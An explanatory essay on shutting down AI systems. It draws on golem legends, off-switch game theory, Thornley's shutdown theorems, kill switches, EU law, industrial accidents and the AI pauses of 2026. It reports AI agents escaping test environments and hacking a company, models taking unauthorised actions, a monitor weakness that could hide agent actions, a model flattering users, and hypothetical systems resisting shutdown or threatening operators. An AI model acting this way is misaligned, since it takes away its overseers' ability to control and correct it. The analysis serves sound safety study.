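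Rabbi Loew stopped his golem on a schedule, and researchers have considered scheduled stops for AI too. Conscious Entities, a philosophy blog, discusses the paper's suggestion of daily scheduled interruptions and compares them to a regular bedtime. Ideally, a system would accept such a pause and finish or secure its work beforehand. A golem that did this would have put down its axe on Friday afternoon and gone to find the rabbi, which would have prevented much of the trouble in Prague.

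### The off-switch game

Utility indifference removes the incentive to interfere with the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a positive incentive to leave it working, and they found one in uncertainty. Their robot's goal is to benefit a particular person, but it is uncertain what would benefit her. When considering a possible action, it can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

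Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the person always knows whether the action is good, she allows it when it is worth 10 and switches the robot off when it would cost 20. Deferring to her is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

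The robot does better to leave the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when the person is perfectly rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Her decision gives the robot information, and having more information can't lower the expected value of its choice.

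Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Deferring is better than acting only when *e* is below one third. If she decides by tossing a coin, *e* is one half and deferring is worth 2. The robot then learns nothing from her decision, so the switch is no more useful to it than a power cut.

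The robot's own confidence matters even more. With the same stakes, a robot that is surer of itself tolerates far fewer human errors.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better while *e* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

These figures are based on both kinds of mistake being equally likely, which underrates the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one setting of their formula, she wrongly stops the good action about 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one only about 2 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 7, compared with 4 for acting alone.

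In the off-switch game, the robot does not always defer to the person with the switch, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think it should. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly certain what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge. But a car that was confident and wrong about its task would also treat an adult as a poor judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* describes the balance a designer has to find between a robot so certain that it has little incentive to defer to a fallible person and one so uncertain that it asks too often to be of much use.

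Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The system might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people. It is unsure how best to satisfy people but certain that satisfaction is its goal, and the programmers' mistake was choosing that goal. The off-switch game rules out this mistake by defining the robot's goal as the person's real benefit.

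### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he published three theorems that suggest agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Thorstad sets out Thornley's first theorem, which concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several familiar ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and it likes a higher chance of something it prefers. He also assumes that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably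 try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two, and a competent agent usually has one.

Thorstad's reply starts with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when Thorstad tells him to. The dog's preference changes once he has heard the order. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request could change an agent's choice by warning it that carrying on may be disastrous, or directly, if the agent would rather not disobey.

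This objection works against anyone who takes the theorem to show that AI systems will fight their operators, but it is less reassuring to someone designing a button. The agent has to trust the warning or care about the request, and people need the button most when they have failed to build an agent that does. Thorstad answers that his dog does not always do what he wants but will not eat him, and that there is likewise a large gap between an agent that sometimes does what people don't want and one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

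In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a conclusion similar to Thornley's from assumptions about training. Many different goals could earn an agent full reward in the situations it meets in training, yet favour different actions in new situations. If one of these goals favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to a state the agent can keep returning to produces another goal. This new goal fits the training equally well and, if the agent is patient enough, favours staying on. When there are many states of this kind, goals that favour staying on outnumber the others.

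The counting argument assumes that every goal that fits the training is equally likely, which Thorstad thinks is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an albino snake just because the case never came up before. Current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. Thorstad's objection is persuasive, and the counting argument adds little to the case that shutdown is hard. In tests, most current models usually shut down when the instruction is clear, but a few have resisted in some conditions.

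### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes dropping a rarely noticed assumption, that an agent can rank any two outcomes. His agents have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers two coins to one if both games last five steps, but has no preference between one coin in a short game and a hundred in a long one.

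Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take the one that offers an extra pound. But a person who can't rank a career in music against one in law may still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds a pound, or even a thousand. Similarly, extra coins don't make Thornley's agent prefer a longer run, so it has no reason to give anything up to keep the button from being pressed.

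Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained small agents to behave like this. The agents move around a grid, collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. Training rewards them for collecting coins efficiently in whatever time they have and for varying the length of their games. The researchers score each agent on neutrality, which is highest when all available lengths are equally likely, and on usefulness, the share of available coins it collects given the length of the game. Their agents came close to the best possible score on both.

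Thorstad argues that an agent can get full marks for usefulness while collecting far fewer coins than it could have. Suppose that a short game offers one coin and a long game a hundred. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects a hundred coins, while a perfectly neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. Both get full marks because each takes every coin available in the time it has. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that he will be better off for not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that his choice affects whether he goes to jail.

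Neutrality can reduce what an agent collects, though how much this matters depends on the task. With two possible lengths, the agent can lose at most half of what it would otherwise collect. With ten, it can lose up to nine tenths. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A developer competing with less cautious rivals would find such a loss hard to accept, unless the agent could be neutral about shutdown and still plan ahead in its ordinary work.

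### An AI whose goal is to be shut down

A designer could make shutdown an agent's main goal instead of making the agent neutral about it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discuss this idea in "Shutdown-seeking AI" (2025), and Conitzer (2026) credits them while developing his own version in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. The agent does useful work only because it can't yet reach its main goal. Its designers might make the work a second-best goal, or promise to shut the agent down in return for doing it.

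Conitzer places the system inside two sandboxes, enclosures that limit what software can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Every dangerous ability is meant to give the system a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For instance, if the designers fear that the system might gain free access to the internet, they set up a public website where a single visit triggers the shutdown. Once the system can browse freely, it can visit the site, and it has every reason to do so before anything else.

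The golem in the Jeremiah legends has a similar wish to stop, though Conitzer does not mention golems. The golem wants to stop because it fears idolatry, and presumably would not want to if its existence were harmless. Conitzer's system wants to stop in any case, and its designers rely on weakness to keep it working. The golem also harms nobody to get its way, which a designer can't assume of an AI system.

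A system that wants to stop but can't reach the button might misbehave until someone presses it. Soares and colleagues found this danger when the reward for shutdown is too high. Conscious Entities describes a milder form, in which "lazy" systems discover that eccentric behaviour gets them a pleasant rest and cultivate it. Conitzer's design partly defends against this, because a system able to do serious harm should already be able to leave the inner sandbox and press the button without hurting anyone. The defence fails if the designers misjudge which abilities are dangerous. For example, a system that could frighten its operators but could not get anyone to visit a website would have a motive to threaten them and no easier way to get shut down.

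Besides misbehaving, the system might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first build other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might also delay shutdown while it arranges the world to suit its plan. Conitzer therefore wants the goal to include stopping quickly and gracefully, but designers would have to define "quickly" and "gracefully" precisely, which is the kind of task that made the original problem hard.

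Conitzer also sketches a proof that the method would prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, given four assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system with abilities between the two before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. He calls these assumptions strong. The last depends on the developers' restraint, and a company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

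### Switches outside the system

Companies that sell AI products have focused on switches that work regardless of the system's incentives. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce. Its "Agent Kill Switch" lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to do anything further. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is its claim about its own product.

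Axios also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, for chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Without one, the chips would stop and the AI system would lose its computing power. This fail-safe arrangement, which is not law, resembles a golem whose name expires.

Soares and colleagues would not be satisfied with this kind of switch alone. They think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but is unable to, since a cleverer system may find a gap that its creators missed. Their warning is a reason to improve the system's incentives while keeping the external switch, because no method for shaping incentives is reliable enough to replace it.

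### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI that helps to select job applicants, decide who gets credit or operate medical devices. This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the means of stopping may vary with the system and its risks.

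The requirement does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For systems in fields the Act lists, such as recruitment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

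The "safe state" requirement covers the part of shutdown that Rabbi Elias got wrong. Article 14 covers incentives less fully. A system that blocked its own stop button would breach the Article because its overseers could not effectively interrupt it, but the Article sets no test for whether a system has an incentive to block it. Under the Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must also suspend its use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

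Most general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, are not high-risk systems in themselves, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. The European Commission can instead require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but taking a model off the market is slower than stopping a copy that is misbehaving now.

The United States has no general federal law that requires a shutdown button. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

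## What it costs to stop a system that others depend on

Stopping a system can cause problems even when the stop button works and the system complies. Stopping may itself do damage, some work may have to continue to keep the stopped system safe, and the people who relied on the system lose whatever it did for them. So far, industrial accidents and computer failures show these problems better than AI does, because investigators and companies have quantified them.

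### The button at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could keep some cooling pumps running while it slowed down. At 01:23:40 they pressed reactor 4's emergency button, which sends neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Over the next three seconds, the reactor's heat output rose from about 200 megawatts to more than 530, and explosions soon destroyed it.

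*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, explains how this could happen. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators raised the absorber, the graphite kept out water, which absorbs more neutrons. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water beneath it, and the chain reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber could get there. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

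The design was also dangerous because, in the reactor's condition that night, more steam in the cooling water increased the power, and more power made more steam.

The button's effect depended on how the operators had run the reactor beforehand. If they had left enough rods partly inserted, the absorbing tips would have begun to cut the power almost at once, but they had pulled nearly all of them out. A calculation after the accident put the remaining margin at the equivalent of 8 rods, below the minimum of 15. The operators probably did not know the margin, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements.

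The advisory group called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". Failing pumps or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same accident. Engineers had found the flaw in 1983 at Ignalina in Lithuania, another plant of the same type. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

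Stopping the golem had the same kind of consequence for the rabbi of Chelm, who was crushed, and he too would have been safer stopping it earlier. The tale is little help with the other two consequences, because fallen clay needs no looking after and only the 2026 short story adds a town that can't manage without its golem.

### Heat after the stop at Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, the shutdown itself worked. When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck, the three reactors then running shut down automatically. But the products of nuclear fission are radioactive, and they go on giving off heat as they decay. A standard approximation for this heat, as a share of the reactor's full power, is

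share = 0.0622 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

where *t* is the number of seconds since the shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running before it. The figures below apply the formula to a reactor with a full power of 2,381 megawatts of heat, the size of Fukushima's units 2 and 3, after a year of running.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water it can boil away |
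| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 6% | 143 MW | 200 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 1% | 24 MW | 33 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 11 MW | 15 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 6 MW | 8 tonnes an hour |
| 1 month | 0.1% | 3 MW | 4 tonnes an hour |

Someone therefore has to keep supplying water long after the reactor has stopped. The earthquake had cut the power lines to the plant, and the reactors had shut down, so they no longer generated electricity. Emergency diesel generators took over, but about fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded most of them, along with much of the electrical equipment. According to the IAEA Director General's report on the accident (2015), the operators then lost the means to cool the fuel, and it melted in all three reactors. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

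Stopping a system can take away something it still needs. The planners at Fukushima knew this and had installed backup generators for that reason, but they had put most of them where a single tsunami could flood them.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed many Windows computers and left them unable to restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to their number because they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

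CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix most of the computers that had already crashed. Someone typically had to start each one in recovery mode and delete a file by hand. Delta Air Lines told US regulators that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It estimated that the outage cost it $380 million in revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, or nearly $80,000 per cancelled flight.

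Nobody chose to stop these computers, and they posed no danger that would have justified stopping them, so the case isolates the harm of losing the service fairly well. Delta's passengers, most of whom had probably never heard of CrowdStrike, bore some of that harm.

### The AI stops of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, each halted some of their own work for safety reasons. A US government order also led Anthropic to withdraw a product.

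OpenAI first stopped some of its work after an incident in July, when its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many tests of Astra, an unreleased model that might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

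OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The only expense it estimated is a permanent one, the computing power for its new monitoring, which equals roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. Forlini also cites a figure from outside experts of $4 million to $15 million, but that is for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack, so it is little help in estimating what the pause cost.

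The second stop came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It was wider than the first, covering training, evaluation and OpenAI's internal use of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering incident to 2 September, which fits badly with an 11-day pause and may be a mistake.

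OpenAI spent part of that pause having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some escaped through previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted training. It is harder to judge how much the pause improved security overall. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

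Anthropic's pauses followed incidents in which its models, while being tested without their cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames three of these incidents on a mistake in an outside company's test environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* adds that some of these environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools when the company published its account on 31 August. The press disagreed on whether the external tests had resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic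 resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic had lifted that pause, while Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* found no date for the tests to resume.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and put that work ahead of other work, including research where necessary. The move began in early April, months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so these engineers would have been diverted to making the systems safer even without the pauses.

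The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the only one of these stops that directly affected the public. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later the US government, worried about a reported way to bypass the model's cyber safeguards, barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

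| Stop | Duration | What stopped | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 19 days | All users' access | No total |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Two weeks; largest run on hold for longer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | "Great cost and delays"; monitoring at about 20% of the computing monitored |
| Anthropic, disclosed on 31 August | Several weeks; longer for some environments | Cyber tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | No total |
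| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | No total |

Most of what stopped was research, which few outsiders depend on. Pausing research mainly causes delay, which matters to a company mostly because its rivals keep going. This is presumably one reason OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that laboratories and countries need tools for coordinating the pace of development. If every laboratory stopped for the same two weeks, none would fall behind the others.

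The research pauses also affected safety work, which requires running AI systems and so stops during a broad pause. OpenAI responded by moving its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first.

### Stopping a system that has spread

In all these cases, a company could stop its own model on computers it controlled or rented. A system that had copied itself to machines around the world would be much harder to stop. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the RAND research organisation, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme responses: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised "tool AI" sent to fight the rogue system. He chose options that one country could in principle carry out alone and quickly, and he calls his examination preliminary.

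Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) summarises Vermeer's finding that each option for stopping a rogue AI has a mixed chance of success and a significant risk of collateral damage. Vermeer told Vox that people propose such measures without considering whether they would work or whether they would cause as many problems as they solve.

In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime, and the electromagnetic pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, around 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse meant to disable an AI system's data centres would also reach hospitals, water pumps and the electricity grid. It might leave nuclear plants shut down and short of power for cooling, as happened at Fukushima. Its effect on the AI system would be uncertain, because most of the streetlights in Hawaii stayed on after the 1962 test.

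Shutting down the internet does no physical damage, but the loss of service is enormous. When Egypt's government shut down most of the country's internet for five days in 2011, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put the direct cost at about $90 million. That figure covers one country at a time when far less depended on the internet. Shutting down the internet to stop a rogue system would also disrupt communication among the people fighting it.

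A hunting program could do less damage than either if it worked as intended. But its makers would be releasing a capable AI system onto other people's computers in an emergency, with little time to test it, and they would need a reliable way to stop it too.

### How dependence grows

Fable 5 had been public for three days when it went offline, and some people already relied on it. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the software developer Simon Willison saw his requests to the model start failing. Vercel, a company that other businesses use to reach AI models, had to suspend its customers' access and could not tell them whether the model would return. Most users could presumably go back to what they had used the week before, but they might have had nothing to go back to if the model had been public for three years.

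Adoption figures are only a loose measure of how much firms depend on AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 3.7 per cent of firms reported using AI in autumn 2023, and 9.7 per cent did in early August 2025. But a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its emails counts the same as one that has closed its customer-service department and given the work to AI, even though the first could stop using AI tomorrow. A better measure would be how long a firm could continue its normal work without AI, and how long it would take to hire and train people to do the work again.

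Dependence of the second sort tends to build up unnoticed. Staff who could do the job by hand leave or get out of practice, and the firm has no reason to replace them while the system works. Other systems come to depend on its output. Competitors adopt it too and cut their prices, so a firm that kept a spare team for emergencies would have costs its rivals had dropped.

Safety work can come to depend on AI systems in the same way. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and AI systems already investigate the alerts from its monitoring. If a company found a fault in all its recent models, including the ones that monitor the others, switching them all off would also switch off its defences, much as shutting down the reactors at Fukushima stopped the plant from generating its own electricity.

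Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues carry the argument much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, much of the pressure to look after people's interests disappears. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, since anyone who refuses falls behind. Losses also spread from one area to another. People who lose economic power, for example, also lose political influence, which makes it harder for them to pass laws that would restore their economic power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power.

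People can know that they depend on a system and still be unable to do without it, as when someone with a long commute and no bus service relies on a car. This weakens the reply that people would see their dependence coming, especially if they had capable AI advisers that were loyal to them, and could then vote for taxes, public ownership or limits on automation. The reply is a good answer to the idea that people would drift into helplessness without noticing, but it says less about how they could stop a system they already need.

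One can also object that people can have power without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, but they own assets and vote, and governments court them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often treat their citizens badly. Norway is an exception, though it was a stable democracy before it found oil. I find the comparison with oil states worrying but too loose to support a prediction.

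Dependence does not always take away control. Cities depend completely on electricity, yet grid operators cut off districts when they have to, and hospitals keep generators for outages. People have had more than a century to make such arrangements. It is uncertain whether they will make similar ones for AI in time, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does not show that they can't.

### A worked example

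Growing dependence on an AI system can change the decision about whether to stop it, even when the danger stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running the system for a year carries an expected loss of 10 from accidents and misuse. Stopping it in the first year would cause a loss of 2, including the benefits people would lose, and this loss doubles every year as more people come to rely on the system. At the start of each year, whoever decides compares the loss from stopping with the expected loss from running the system that year.

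| Year | Loss from running | Cost of stopping | Stop? | Cost after a planned wind-down | Stop? | Loss if the danger doubles too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | Yes | 1 | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | Yes | 2 | Yes | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | Yes | 4 | Yes | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | No | 8 | Yes | 80 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | No | 16 | No | 160 |

Stopping the system is worth the cost through year three but not in year four, although the system is still just as dangerous. Because the cost of stopping doubles every year, a planned wind-down that halves it keeps stopping worthwhile for one more year.

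If the danger also doubles each year, stopping is always the better choice, because the loss from running is always five times the cost of stopping. If the danger grows more slowly than the cost, stopping is better only until the cost overtakes the loss. For example, if the danger grew by half each year, stopping would be better through year six, when the loss would be about 76 and the cost 64. In year seven, the loss would be about 114 and the cost 128.

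The example depends heavily on looking only one year ahead. A final stop in year four costs 16 once but avoids a loss of 10 in every later year, so it is worth doing over two years, when it saves 20. Looking two years ahead instead of one extends the time in which stopping is worthwhile by exactly one year, and looking four years ahead extends it by two. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results will therefore conclude that it is too late to stop well before someone with a longer view does. If the cost of stopping recurs every year because people keep missing the service, the longer view gives no such advantage.

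Waiting also adds to the total loss, even while stopping is still worthwhile. Someone who stops at the start of the first year loses 2. Someone who waits until the start of the third year has an expected loss of 20 by then and loses another 8 by stopping, for a total of 28. The owner of the growing golem was also tempted to wait.

Delay is even more tempting because an expected loss is an average. An expected loss of 10 a year could mean a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 1,000. Such a system would have about a 90 per cent chance of running for ten years without trouble, and the people who wanted to stop it would look mistaken throughout.

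### Making a stop cheaper

Stopping a system in stages gives those who depend on it time to adjust. OpenAI restarted in stages in August, checking its research workloads one at a time before letting them resume. When Fable 5 was suspended, the government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from other users, so Americans lost the model too.

However, a gradual stop prolongs the danger. In the worked example, suppose that a wind-down halves the cost of stopping but takes three months, during which the expected loss is 2.5. In year one it saves only 1, so stopping at once is better. In year three it saves 4, which justifies the delay. In year four it brings the total to 10.5, slightly more than the loss from running the system for the whole year. A wind-down is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about ten weeks, or if people do most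 of the preparation before anyone decides to stop. It is also a poor choice for a system that might use the time to resist.

A substitute reduces how much service dependents lose. Fable 5 returned with a new filter for the technique that had alarmed the government, and Anthropic now sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the filter stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more legitimate coding work than before. The substitute may be much worse for some jobs. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* quotes a benchmarking group whose debugging score for Fable 5 fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model returned. The group blamed the drop on requests going to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified this.

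A substitute should also be free of the fault that made the stop necessary. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the disputed report. If so, rerouting a request protects the public only as far as Opus 4.8's own safeguards are good. A second model from the same company would also be useless if the whole company had to stop. Firms that want real protection need a different supplier or people who can still do the work, and both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

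Rehearsing a shutdown shows whether the substitutes work. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes an unusually bold rehearsal at Google. Chubby, an internal service that helps other programs coordinate, was so reliable that engineers began to build systems that could not run without it. Google's engineers now take Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it has not failed enough by itself, which exposes these dependencies while they are still new and easy to remove.

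Rabbi Loew's household managed without a golem every Sabbath, so nobody could come to need one every day. The town in the 2026 short story lost this weekly practice at doing without the golem when its rabbi gave up stopping it on Fridays.

Governments can also rehearse the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what was happening and recommend a response. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to order a stop, but finding out what would break requires actually switching something off, as Google does.

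### Do cheap stops invite needless ones?

If stopping a system becomes easy, people may do it too readily. Anthropic made a version of this argument about Fable 5, saying that no advanced model resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. If each isolated success led to a withdrawal, it argued, companies would find it extremely difficult to release such models. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the company also said that competing models could produce similar results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if its tests were right, suspending Fable 5 removed little danger.

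A sensible policy for stopping a system will lead to some needless stops. Suppose that ignoring a real danger does 100 units of harm and stopping the system does 8. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 8 per cent. If stopping does only 4 units of harm, the threshold falls to 4 per cent. The lower threshold adds stops for alarms that have a 4 to 8 per cent chance of being real, so more than nine in ten of the added stops will be needless. Each is still the right decision, just as it is right to leave a building when the fire alarm rings.

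People weigh the decision to stop a system badly when others bear the losses. The US government lost far less from suspending Fable 5 than Anthropic and its customers did, so it had less reason to look for a narrower measure. A company deciding about its own product will tend to stop too rarely, because it loses the revenue if it stops, while strangers bear much of the harm if it continues. Reducing the losses from a stop helps with the company's reluctance, but may give governments even less reason to look for narrower measures.

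One remedy is to ask for more evidence when stopping a system would be more disruptive. OpenAI's new procedure does something like this for training runs and evaluations, where a stop causes little disruption. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A 30-minute limit is reasonable for a single training run, which OpenAI can restart. It would be reckless for a system that runs a hospital, unless the hospital had practised working without it.

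## What can be restored after a stop

After stopping a system, people may want to run it again and to undo what it did. OpenAI faced both tasks in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later the company began to bring back the previous version. This was easy because it had kept a copy, but it could not take back the advice the flattering version had already given or find out what people had done as a result.

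### The golem in the attic

Rosenberg gave the Prague golem its most orderly ending. Leiman reports that in Rosenberg's book, Loew makes the golem on 20 Adar 1580, around the start of spring, and unmakes it on Lag Ba-Omer, a minor spring festival, in 1590. Loew no longer needs a guard by then because the threat of the blood libel has passed. He tells the golem to sleep in the attic of the Old-New Synagogue, and after midnight he goes up with the two men who helped him make it, his son-in-law Isaac Katz and a pupil. They reverse the ritual they used to make it, starting at its head instead of its feet. They walk around it seven times, reciting the letters in reverse, and it becomes a lump of clay. They cover it with old prayer shawls and pages from worn-out holy books stored in the attic, and Loew later forbids anyone to go up there.

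Katz belongs to the priestly line, whose members must keep away from corpses, so Loew first rules that a dead golem does not count as a corpse.

Some people believed that the golem could live again if the Jews of Prague needed it. But if a reversed recitation had stopped it, the old clay would be little help, because the makers would have to repeat the whole ritual and could do that with fresh clay from the river. They needed to preserve the knowledge of how to make a golem, which a locked attic does not protect.

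Rosenberg did not need to revive the golem for his 1913 sequel, which is also set in 1590. In it, Loew travels to London and works miracles to recover the stolen jewels of the high priest's breastplate. *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (Leiman, 2004) shows that Rosenberg took the plot and the characters' names from a short story by Arthur Conan Doyle.

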